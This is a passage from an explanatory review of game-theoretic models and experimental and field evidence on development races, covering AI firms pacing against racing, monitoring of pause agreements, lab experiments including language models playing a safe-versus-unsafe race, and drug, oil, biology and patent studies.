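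In the example, the effective hazard is 3% a year, in the middle range. The leader is at the safety threshold, three years of full-speed work ahead of its rival. If it slows to half speed, its rival catches up in six years. Slowing down is worth 11.10 years of current profit to the leader if both firms then pace, but only 10.19 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again. Racing from the start is worth 10.34, so the leader will slow down only if it expects its rival to stop racing once they are level. In this range, whether the firms pace depends on what each expects of the other.

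Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the danger is greater, or firms are more patient. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.3% and 0.7% a year. But racing firms would also pull away from the safety threshold more slowly. If the hazard rate starts at zero and rises steadily with the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety research gets to full speed.

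Even in an equilibrium with pacing, firms do not pace from every starting point. If the hazard rate were 3% a year at any point above the threshold, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 3.7 years. If it would take longer, they would race forever, because they would give up too much growth while waiting and remain in danger for too long. An agreement to pace therefore has to begin before capabilities get too far ahead of safety.

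These equilibria depend only on where the firms currently stand, but firms could also punish each other for past behavior. Each could pace as long as the other always has, and otherwise race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard rate never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing exactly when each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing. With the profits used here, that condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, so the threat does not make pacing possible in any new cases. Under some conditions, firms can earn more by taking turns running ahead of safety than by pacing, but this brings back the risk of disaster.

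### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

AI companies often use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals can't see a capability until it is deployed, and it brings no profit or danger before then.

A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead of (1−g)L before its rival notices. The rival can respond by racing, but it never catches up because both then move at the same speed. A longer lag makes secretly speeding up more tempting. With the numbers above and a constant hazard rate above the safety threshold, the longest lag that allows pacing is as follows.

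| Hazard rate above the safety threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 1.67% a year | None |
| 1.75% | 7 months |
| 2% | 2.6 years |
| 2.5% | 8 years |
| 3% | 18 years |
| 3.33% or more | Any |

In this example, a lag of a few months would matter only if pacing were barely better than racing. The lag would matter more if firms had more to gain from getting ahead. Suppose a firm's own progress raised its profit at a rate of 100% a year and its rival's progress lowered it at 95%. At a hazard rate of 10% a year, pacing would then be possible only if the lag were at most 1.6 years, whereas with the earlier numbers it would be possible with any lag.

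Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by giving access to an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Rivals would then detect a secret advance sooner. But in this version of the model, joint racing remains an equilibrium however long detection takes, so openness can make pacing possible but doesn't ensure it.

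The delay that firms can tolerate may also shrink over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause in development between two countries whose stock of computing power keeps growing. If one secretly resumes development, it will advance faster the later it starts. In Gan's illustration, a follower that resumed at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that resumed two years later would need only 5.7 months. Each country therefore has less time to respond to cheating as the pause goes on, so deterring it takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth.

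Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which is longer than either limit. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the argument, so the exact dates mean little, but an agreement that is easy to monitor at first may become harder to monitor.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more optimistic account of monitoring. It argues that if a leader can confirm that its rival will be unable to deploy advanced AI for a long time, the leader no longer has to fear preemption and can put safety first. This works only if the rival is far behind. Monitoring that shows a close race could have the opposite effect, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

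### More firms, and danger that nobody fully understands

Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* also works with more than two firms. The last firm still racing would stop at the ceiling, so the last two would too, and so on. Adding firms can raise the ceiling, however. In the market-share example, ten level firms would each have a tenth of the market and could raise their profit at a rate of 1.2 a year by advancing. The ceiling would rise from 3.47 to 4.48 years, and the chance of a disaster before reaching it from 78% to 92%. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that a more fragmented industry takes more risk, although they derive it differently.

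The results on delay and trust cover only two firms. More firms would probably make trust harder, because the danger remains if even one firm never stops. If a firm had ten rivals and thought each was 90% likely to be rational, independently of the others, it would put the chance that all ten were rational at only 35%.

Each additional firm might also add to the danger, for example by running its own risky experiments. One firm's exit then makes it safer for the others to continue. Fudenberg and Koh show that the ceiling in this case depends on the hazard rate that a single active firm creates. If that rate were half the one in the market-share example, the ceiling would rise from 3.47 to 5.20 years.

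Both papers also assume that the firms know the hazard rate at every level of capability, and therefore agree on it, even if they don't know where disaster lies. Real developers disagree widely about this rate. If firms were unsure of it, each year without a disaster would be evidence that it is low. For example, if the rate were equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 a year, a firm that had gone two years without a disaster should be 86% confident that it is 0.1. Firms would then grow bolder as the race went on, much as they do in the bad-news race when their tests keep finding nothing.

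The firms also have no private evidence of danger. If they did, a rival could learn about the technology, as well as about the firm, from seeing a firm stop. In the market-share example, A stops at 1.01 years and B continues to 2.34. If seeing A stop convinced B that the hazard rate was twice what it had thought, B would continue only to 1.41. A firm with evidence of danger might therefore be able to end a race early by stopping first. Because stopping is expensive, rivals would have more reason to believe a firm that stopped than one that only made an unsupported claim of danger.

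A firm that saw its rival continue might also conclude that the rival had found nothing wrong, when the rival was continuing because it had drawn the same conclusion about the firm. This is close to the survivor's curse in Moscarini and Squintani's research race, except that the firms would discover their mistake through a disaster. The laboratory in Ding's model has private evidence, but it cannot stop and wait for its rival to follow.

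## Laboratory experiments on races

The models so far assume that players respond optimally to their rivals. Experiments can test this because the experimenter controls the prize and what each player knows, and can run the same task with and without a rival. They provide good evidence that rivalry makes people act sooner and on less information, but very little evidence about disclosure.

### Choosing when to invest

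In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) had people choose when to seize an investment whose value kept changing. They found that competition drastically lowered the value at which people invested. The details below come from the 2008 working paper version, which covers 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

Each student watched the value of an investment, which started at 50 and moved up or down by 3% five times a second, slightly more often up than down. The opportunity to invest could vanish at any moment. It lasted 29 seconds on average for half the students and 67 seconds for the other half. Each student also had a private cost of investing, equally likely to be anything from 50 to 80. The first to invest earned the current value minus their cost, and the others earned nothing. Students played 10 rounds alone, then 25 in groups of three that changed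 every round, then 10 more alone.

A student investing alone should wait until the value reaches 1.5 times the cost in the short version and 1.8 times the cost in the long one. In a group of three, a student with cost C should invest when the value reaches about

(2C + 80) / 3

or slightly sooner. With a cost of 65, this means waiting for 97.5 or 117 alone but investing at 70 against two rivals. Competition doesn't remove the whole profit here because costs are private. A student with a low cost can hold out for some profit, since both rivals probably have higher costs, but a student with a cost of 80 can't hold out for any.

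In groups of three, the median value at investment was 66 or 67, close to the prediction. In the first 10 rounds, it was about 80 in the short version and 87 in the long one. The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the investments, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5%. Students who played alone mostly invested well before the best time, so rivalry made less difference than predicted.

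In theory, students with higher costs should also accept smaller profits, by about one point for every three points of cost. Most students instead held out for roughly the same profit whatever their cost. They lost little money through this mistake, since a student who always demanded the best fixed profit would have lost less than one cent a round. A student with a cost above 65 could expect to earn less than 7.5 cents a round however well they played. When Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to choices with more money at stake, the pattern came closer to the theory.

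Students also demanded less profit as the rounds went by. They held out for 7 or 8 points at first, and this fell by about 0.1 points a round in the short version and 0.2 in the long one. Losing races was a large part of the reason. Students lowered their demand by about 0.4 points for every point of profit they missed by being too slow. Rivals in the first worked example also undercut each other, but they reason it out in advance instead of learning it from losing, as these students did.

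The experiment tests the pressure to preempt but not learning from rivals. The students could all see what the investment was worth, and they did not find out until the round was over whether a rival had invested, so they had nothing to infer from a rival's inactivity.

### Committing on less evidence

In a race with an uncertain project, acting sooner means acting on less evidence. Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, studied this with 260 students at Arizona State University. A journal approved their design and planned analysis before they collected the data.

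Each student saw a grid of 25 hidden tiles, each yellow or blue, and had to guess which colour was in the majority. They could turn over one tile a second before guessing. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one lost 15 cents, although the students didn't know the exact amounts. Some played alone for 20 minutes. Others raced against the recorded performance of an earlier solo player on the same grids. If the earlier player had already guessed correctly, a slower guess neither earned nor lost money.

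A student who guesses first earns 2p − 1 points on average, where p is the chance of being right. A student who guesses second earns (2p − 1)(1 − r) on average, where r is the chance that the rival was right, assuming that the two students' mistakes are independent. If the rival is right 90% of the time, a student who guesses first with 80% confidence earns 0.6 points on average, while one who waits for 95% confidence and guesses second earns 0.09.

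Students with a rival turned over 3.7 fewer tiles per grid than those without one (95% interval: 2.4 to 5.0) and were 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly (95% interval: 3 to 11).

In a second version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before turning over each tile, so those with a rival could also win by working faster. They solved each problem 0.02 seconds faster than students without a rival, but the data are consistent with a difference anywhere from 0.40 seconds faster to 0.35 seconds slower. They again turned over fewer tiles and made more mistakes. Tiokhin and Derex call the result on effort inconclusive and note that other experiments have found that competition makes people work harder. Guessing early may have been an easier way to win than working faster.

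These results support the prediction that rivalry makes people commit at a lower level of confidence. They may understate the effect, because solo players also had a reason to hurry. Faster guesses let them attempt more grids in 20 minutes. The rival was a recording of someone who hadn't been racing, so the experiment shows how people react to a rival, but not how confident players would be when they commit if both sides were reacting to each other.

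Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2019), in *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies*, studied that second question with a computer simulation instead of people. Simulated scientists competed to be first to get a statistically significant result. A larger sample made a real effect easier to detect but took longer to collect, increasing the risk that a rival would publish first. Over time, competition led the population to use smaller samples.

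*Rivals in the dark* studies people choosing between uncertain options when a rival may take the better one while they are still gathering information. Competition drastically reduced how much people searched. In simulations of the same game, searching very little was the best policy for someone who expected rivals to choose quickly or didn't know how long they would take.

### Whether people foresee the winner's curse

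In the bad-news race, the winner's curse comes from what players can learn from a rival's silence. Players in the timing and tile experiments couldn't learn anything from it, so the main evidence on whether people foresee the curse comes from auctions.

Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, sold items of unknown value to people who had already taken part in similar auctions. Each bidder received a private estimate that lay within a known distance of the true value. Groups of three or four bidders usually made a profit, though less than the theory predicts. Groups of six or seven lost money on average.

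If estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere within 12 of the true value, the highest of four is too high by 7.2 on average, and the highest of seven by 9. Bidders should therefore allow for a larger error when they have more rivals, but Kagel and Levin's subjects became more aggressive. They had learned from experience to avoid losses in small groups, but this did not carry over to large ones.

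Kagel and Levin also tested disclosure by announcing the lowest private estimate to everyone. This raised prices in small groups, as Milgrom's theory predicts, but lowered them in large groups because it made over-optimistic bidders more realistic. The effect of disclosure therefore depended on whether bidders were already allowing for the winner's curse.

The same would be true of a preemption race. In the two-firm example with a cost of 0.7, suppose that both firms ignore the winner's curse. Under full secrecy, each would invest as soon as its own tests made it 70% confident, after 1.06 years. Together they would fund 67% of bad projects and lose 0.086 per race before discounting. Full disclosure removes the winner's curse, so they would fund only 43% of bad projects and break even. So disclosure would prevent some bad investments, which it doesn't do when firms foresee the curse.

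No experiment appears to vary whether rivals see each other's failures in a preemption race. Such an experiment could compare the share of bad projects that people fund under secrecy and under disclosure. Equal shares would support the irrelevance result, whereas if disclosure lowered the share, people would probably be neglecting the winner's curse.

The most closely related experiment, *Contests with sequential moves* (2024), varies whether players see what their rivals invest. It covers every possible order of moves among three players, from all at once to one after another. In theory, total investment should rise when more players can see earlier moves, because the first to move invests heavily and the others give up. In the experiment, it fell. Later players responded aggressively to what they saw, and first movers learned to invest less.

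This result is a reason for caution about models like Kocourek's, in which a firm reveals its progress to discourage a rival, because real rivals may compete harder instead. However, the players learned only about one another's investments and got no evidence about whether a shared project was any good.

### A race between safe and unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival companies in a technology race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the task.

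In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move advances a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5 steps. An Unsafe move also earns 1.4 more points than a Safe move in that round, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie share the prize.

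The winner then faces a private risk of a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. This risk is the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum, which was fixed at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tie each face their own risk, but a loser faces none.

The table shows what a player can expect to earn, in points, from a race of nine rounds.

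| Player's moves | Rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Safe | All Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| One Unsafe | All Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| All Unsafe | All Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| All Safe | All Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| All Unsafe | All Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two players do much better if both always play Safe than if both always play Unsafe. But a single Unsafe move beats a rival who always plays Safe and adds at most 10 percentage points of risk. Some Unsafe play is therefore attractive at every risk level, and people who choose it aren't necessarily ignoring the danger.

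Fernández Domingos and Han planned to compare maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and expected people to play Unsafe less often at 90%. But from the second round on, 56% of moves were Unsafe in both groups. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their moves either. A model of four simple strategies predicts a sharp switch from Unsafe to Safe play between these two risk levels. It came close to the observed behaviour only when the researchers added much more randomness.

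The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10% later. Its members played Unsafe 64% of the time, more often than the groups with higher maximum risks. Lower risk may not explain this difference, because 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant in a regression that accounts for nationality, age, sex, risk attitudes and the links between players in the same pair.

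The finding in the paper's title is exploratory because it comes from analyses that were not originally planned. In the fullest of these, a player with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after both players have just played Safe would have about a 65% chance if the rival had played Unsafe instead. Being one step further behind would instead raise the player's chance from 50% to about 57%.

The evidence on being behind is weaker. The result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). It also applies only after the player's own Safe moves. After an Unsafe move against a Safe rival, the estimate has the opposite sign. In another regression, which lets the tendency to play Unsafe vary between pairs, the effects of the rival's last move (p = 0.057) and of being behind (p = 0.064) both narrowly miss significance.

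The rules also give players who are behind a reason other than fear to play Unsafe. Only winners and players who tie can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose gains 1.4 points from each Unsafe move at no risk. In a real race, however, a losing company could still cause an accident.

The experiment is closest to Armstrong and colleagues' model, except that a setback harmed only the player who took the risk. Both players always saw each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment didn't test whether secrecy would make them more careful. The stakes were a few pounds for about 20 minutes of work, and the players were anonymous strangers with no reputation to protect.

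### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this race and compared them with the 340 people who had finished it. Each model played against a copy of itself and produced 60 records of play. All the results are exploratory.

Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%.

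People and models can have similar averages but play differently. Pham and colleagues used clustering to identify eleven common patterns of play in the records. People showed all eleven, but every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two, and 95% of those from GPT-5-nano fell into three. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of the eleven. An experimenter who replaced people with copies of one model would therefore miss most of the variety in how people play.

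The models also reacted differently to risk. When the maximum risk rose from 10% to 90%, Gemini 3 Flash went from playing Unsafe every time to 54% of the time, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15%. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk, a sharper switch than any seen in people.

Pham and colleagues ran races of three to five players with the two GPT models to study the effect of being behind. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, GPT-5-nano instead played Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

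The reversal may not mean that leading encourages risk, because Unsafe moves are faster and players already inclined to make them tend to end up in front. This also complicates the human finding that winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. To separate the effect of position from a player's inclination, an experimenter would have to assign positions at random, for example by giving a randomly chosen player a head start.

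The wording of the prompt often affected the models' play more than the state of the race did. In the models that received the full range of descriptions, changing the executive's described attitude from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's willingness to gamble, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how they played. These results aren't directly comparable, because the description in a prompt works as an instruction, while the test on people measures an attitude they already had.

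A model may also make plausible moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected earnings only 17% of the time.

They also replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and framed the race with several different stories. Qwen's moves varied with the story when P meant Safe but not when Q did, although the game was identical. The comprehension test covers only Qwen, so it doesn't show whether the other seven models understood the race.

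## Field evidence from drugs, oil, science and patents

Researchers can't control what firms know outside the laboratory, so they study industries with good records of what each firm did and when its rivals could see it. These records show that firms respond to one another's results, but they provide much less evidence about whether publishing those results makes anyone better off.

### Drug companies that see a rival's drug fail

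*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) measured whether having one less competitor or the bad news about the technology matters more to a drug company when a rival gives up on a drug. The data cover 10,639 projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014, where a project is one drug in development for one disease. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, and about 16% of the projects that reach it win approval.

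Most drugs act on a particular molecule in the body, called the target, and part of a drug's value is common to every company pursuing the same target in the same way. If blocking a target does nothing for Alzheimer's disease, no drug that works by blocking it will help Alzheimer's patients. Other problems are private, such as side effects from one drug's own chemistry. Companies have to list their trials in public registries, so rivals can see what they are testing. When a company stops, rivals usually find out from a press release or financial filing, which may give little explanation.

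Krieger measured how often companies dropped related projects in the six months after each failure, and compared that rate with the rate for projects of the same age and for the same disease that had no such news.

| The rival's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies drop their own project | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same target, same disease | +109% | +72% to +155% |
| Same target, different disease | +17% | +5% to +31% |
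| Different target, same disease | −5% | −14% to +5% |

Bad news about the technology therefore outweighs the benefit of losing a competitor. The benefit does show up in diseases for which few other companies are developing drugs, where companies became more likely to continue development after a rival's drug aimed at a different target failed.

Companies officially ended 1.2% of their projects in an average quarter, so even a doubled rate is low. About 19 in 20 companies had not announced an exit six months after the closest kind of rival failed. These failures are much weaker evidence than the conclusive failures in the bad-news race, because a company can hope that the problem was specific to its rival's molecule.

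Krieger has some good evidence against another explanation, that companies testing the same idea independently get bad results at about the same time. Companies did not drop projects more often in the months before a rival's announcement. The effect was also about as large among projects in their first 18 months of phase II, when most companies would not have had their own final results, since the median trial lasts two and a half years.

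Some companies have said that they were reacting to a rival. In 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same target, citing the failure of a competitor's trial. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another drug with that target, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

Krieger estimates that if companies had ignored failures of drugs with the same target, they would have kept phase II projects going for another 1,683 quarters in total, or 3.7% longer, at a cost of more than $2 billion. Bobtcheff and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of saving. The estimate assumes that companies would have started the same projects. It also can't show whether companies were right to stop, since some may have abandoned drugs that would have worked.

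Seeing rivals' results may also affect which projects companies start. Companies with more than five rivals on the same target were 24% more likely to drop a project at any given point in phase II. Krieger suggests that companies take on riskier drugs when they expect to learn from others' trials. The higher dropout rate could also arise because popular targets are harder to develop drugs for.

Companies don't announce every failure. Of the projects Krieger could follow for long enough, companies officially ended 37%. If we also count projects with no further reported activity, the share rises to 51%, so more than a quarter of the discontinued projects ended without an announcement.

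A legal duty to publish results doesn't fully solve this problem. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to post results under US law. Sponsors met the one-year deadline for 41% of the trials and had posted results for 64% by the time of the study. Companies complied more often than universities. DeVito and colleagues did not study how rivals used the results.

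### Oil companies that wait for a neighbour's well

The United States sells offshore tracts before companies drill, so nobody can take a company's oil by drilling first. The company may still want its neighbours to drill first so it can learn from their wells.

Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, studied 2,255 tracts off Texas and Louisiana that the government leased out between 1954 and 1979. Nearby tracts often share the same geology, so a dry well on one makes oil on the others less likely. Companies can see a neighbour drilling, and a discovery is hard to hide for long because the neighbour has to drill more wells to produce the oil. A company loses its lease if it does not begin exploring within five years.

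Hendricks and Porter model this as a war of attrition. Suppose two companies own neighbouring tracts, each worth $3.65 million on average after the cost of drilling. A well costs $1.5 million, takes three months to drill, and has an even chance of being dry. Waiting for a quarter costs a company 1% in interest, or $36,500. If its neighbour drills that quarter, the company can avoid a dry well of its own about half the time, which saves it roughly $750,000 on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the neighbour has more than about a 5% chance of drilling that quarter.

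In equilibrium, each company has a 5% chance of drilling each quarter until one of them has drilled. There is a 15% chance that both wait until the last quarter of the lease and then drill at the same time, so neither learns from the other.

One owner of both tracts would drill the first immediately and use the result to decide whether to drill the second. The two tracts would then be worth about $8.0 million together, compared with $7.3 million if two companies owned them separately. Each company earns only what it would have made by drilling at once because, as in Chamley and Gale's model, the losses from delay offset the whole gain from learning.

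The next table shows the share of undrilled tracts that companies began to explore in each year of the lease. An area is a group of tracts that the government sold in the same year and zone.

| Year of the lease | Areas with 10 tracts or fewer | Areas with more than 20 tracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 32% |
| 2 | 25% | 23% |
| 3 | 19% | 15% |
| 4 | 14% | 17% |
| 5 | 35% | 30% |

Companies drilled their most promising tracts early, which explains why the drilling rate fell at first. It jumped near the end because companies that had been waiting ran out of time. The tracts they drilled in the last year were less likely to contain oil or gas worth producing, and the finds were smaller. They never explored 24% of the tracts, although they had paid an average of $2.9 million for each of these.

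If neighbours had coordinated, they would have finished exploring long before the leases ran out. But in 23 of the 30 largest areas, companies were still starting to explore new tracts in the fifth year. This was true of only 69 of the 201 smallest areas, so companies may have coordinated where there were few tracts.

Hendricks and Porter found that the timing of drilling fits a model of companies waiting for one another. They had no comparison group of companies that couldn't see their neighbours' wells. A company might also postpone drilling a poor tract for other reasons, such as a shortage of rigs. Waiting for a better oil price is a less likely reason, because prices hardly changed during most of the period.

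The direct evidence of learning is mixed. As a lease went on, the company's original bid predicted less well whether it would drill, and nearby drilling became a more important predictor. But the number of nearby wells predicted further drilling better than the number of nearby successes did. Among the tracts that companies drilled, more nearby successes were associated with lower revenues, other things being equal. Hendricks and Porter suggest that companies may have learned of the successes late or misjudged what they meant.

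Companies were waiting because they expected to see the results, so more disclosure wouldn't have solved this problem. Secrecy would have removed the reason to wait, but companies would have repeated one another's dry wells. An agreement about who drills first would have been better than either. Hendricks and Porter think such agreements were rare partly because companies interpreted the seismic data differently. Companies may also have feared losing an advantage in later auctions if they explained their interpretations.

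### How much a scooped scientist loses

Scientists can't sell the right to a discovery in advance, so they risk being "scooped" when another team publishes first. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, the effect of disclosure depends on how much the loser of such a race still gets. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) estimates the loser's reward in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

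Two teams working on the same protein are trying to find the same structure, and its scientific value is mostly common to both. They seldom know about each other because the field is secretive. Journals require them to upload their finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before they publish. The archive keeps the structure hidden until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later.

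Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which the losing team had uploaded its structure before the winner's became public. The loser had therefore finished its work without copying and would have been first if the winner had not competed. Winning teams had slightly better track records, which predicted about 6% more citations. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the results.

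Losing papers were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published, but they were about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They received 21% fewer citations over five years, or 44% of the two papers' combined total. Most of the citation gap came from publishing in less prominent journals.

The 21% applies to teams that lost narrowly. Papers that came out within a month of the winner's had no citation penalty, while those that came out eight months later had one of about 50%. Teams that had collected their data but not yet uploaded a structure when the winner published got 28% fewer citations. The 28% leaves out teams that gave up before uploading. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer than teams that lost after uploading, and used some of that time to add more structures or explain what the protein does.

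In the five years after being scooped, scientists also received 20% fewer citations to their other papers, and those early in their careers received 34% fewer. The winner's share of citations depended on how well known each team was. A well-known team received 65% of the citations when it beat a little-known one, but a little-known team received only 46% when it beat a well-known one.

Scientists act on the losses they expect, which may be larger than their actual losses. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected the loser of a race to get 59% fewer citations. The respondents estimated a 27% chance of being scooped between submission and publication, when the actual chance was about 3%. Only 9% of the people invited responded, so the survey may have attracted those who worry most.

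The difference between 21% and 59% matters once we include the cost of research. Suppose that a project costs 0.6 and the winner receives 1, as in the earlier example of disclosure between unequal firms. A loser who has paid the same cost and receives 21% less earns a profit of 0.19, about half of the winner's 0.40. That is just above 0.175, the second-place profit needed to ensure that the disclosure rule in that example raises welfare. A team that expected to receive 59% less would expect to lose money by finishing second. If it could stop in time, it would give up and earn nothing, so it would see the race as winner-takes-all.

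Citations only roughly measure what scientists want, and structural biology is unusual because rival teams seek a single right answer. The evidence still suggests that science is far from winner-takes-all when teams finish close together, though many scientists believe it is closer to that. It also seems closer to winner-takes-all for teams that finish well behind.

### Faster work and worse results

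If being first is valuable, scientists should hurry most on the most important problems. Hill and Stein (2025) tested this in *Race to the Bottom* with the same archive, which scores each structure on its precision and its fit to the experimental data. They used facts known before a team started, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations its structure would receive.

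Structures in the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to involve a race than those in the 10th. Teams finished these more promising structures more than two months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Important proteins might be harder to study, which would also lower the quality of the results. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded "structural genomics" groups, which aim to solve a wide variety of protein structures. These groups have less reason to race, and only about 20% of their structures appear in journals, compared with over 80% of other teams'. The drop in quality on important proteins was smaller for these groups than for other teams, but it should have been just as large if difficulty were the whole explanation. In a separate survey experiment, scientists in several fields said they would work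 faster and do fewer checks on a project described as more competitive.

Later teams usually solve the important proteins again and eventually recover most of the lost quality. The main cost is therefore duplication, because a better structure nearly always requires a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that, at $120,000 per structure, scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that the first team had rushed. We should weigh this spending against the value of having an important structure two months sooner.

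These studies show that competition makes scientists publish too early and leads others to repeat the work. They don't show whether it leads to more bad projects, because the archive contains only solved structures. If a laboratory spends a year failing to grow usable crystals, the archive has no record of it, so rivals can't learn from the failure and economists can't study how they would respond.

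### Results that scientists never write up

To find out how many failures stay hidden, researchers need a list of studies compiled before anyone knew the results. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, used a US programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists chosen by competition. The programme records every experiment, so they could trace what became of 221 studies.

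About 60% of the studies with strong results had been published in a journal, compared with about 20% of those with null results, in which the expected effect did not appear. Most of the gap arose before submission. Researchers had not written up about 65% of the null results, and many said they did not expect anyone to publish them.

In terms of the bad-news race, this suggests that failures get little publicity in social science, although a null result is weaker evidence than a conclusive failure. These researchers mostly kept quiet because they saw little reward for writing a paper, whereas the firms in Akcigit and Liu's model do so to mislead a rival. A small reward for publishing failures might therefore have more effect on them than on a firm that has an advantage to protect. Franco and colleagues did not study whether anyone else repeated the unpublished experiments, so their results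 can't show how much duplicated work the silence caused.

### Making patent applications public

The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 comes closest to an experiment in mandatory disclosure. The US patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, which often took years. Under the Act, it publishes most applications 18 months after filing, though inventors who don't seek patents abroad can opt out. The change applied to applications filed on or after 29 November 2000.

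Whether a technical approach works matters to every inventor pursuing it, but before the Act an inventor could spend years on an invention that a rival had already submitted. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared US patents with European patents on the same inventions. Europe already published applications after 18 months, so trends that affected an invention in both places should appear in both sets of patents.

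After the Act, later inventors cited US patents sooner and more often. Very similar patents began to overlap less, and more distantly related ones began to overlap more. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. Hegde and colleagues take this as evidence that inventors duplicated less work and built more on what others had done. They also found that companies gained more from early publication in fields where patents had taken longer to be granted, and that these companies increased their research spending by about 4% for each standard deviation of extra delay.

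More research spending could mean that inventors had better ideas to work on or that they were racing harder. Citations and overlap don't show which, because neither measures whether inventors filed too early or what the extra research was worth. The Act also mainly publicises successes, since an application reveals an approach that its inventor thinks is worth protecting, whereas the models of bad-news races are about approaches that failed. The study therefore supports disclosure as a way to reduce duplication, but it doesn't test the prediction that publishing failures makes firms invest sooner.

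### Learning and preemption together

The settings differ in whether a rival can take the prize, as well as in what firms can learn from one another.

| Setting | What rivals see | Can a rival take the prize? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (Krieger) | Trials and most official exits | Partly | Companies drop similar drugs more often after a failure |
| Offshore oil (Hendricks and Porter) | Bids, drilling and, later, discoveries | No | Companies wait for their neighbours to drill |
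| Structural biology (Hill and Stein) | Almost nothing until publication | Partly | Scientists hurry, and others redo the work |
| Patents (Hegde and colleagues) | Applications after 18 months | Mostly | Inventors duplicate less and build more on others' work |

Oil companies move too late because they can learn a lot from their neighbours and can't lose their tracts to them. Structural biologists are close to the opposite extreme. They learn almost nothing until a rival publishes and can lose much of the credit, so they move too early. The models predict this difference, but the two industries are so different that many other things could explain it.

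Drug companies can learn from a rival's failure, but while they wait, their patents keep running and a competitor might reach the market first. Krieger found that companies ahead of the failing rival reacted at least as strongly as those behind it, which doesn't suggest that followers were deliberately waiting to learn. But the study measures when companies quit, and to test the irrelevance result we would also need to know whether the companies that continued had moved faster because they could see one another's failures.

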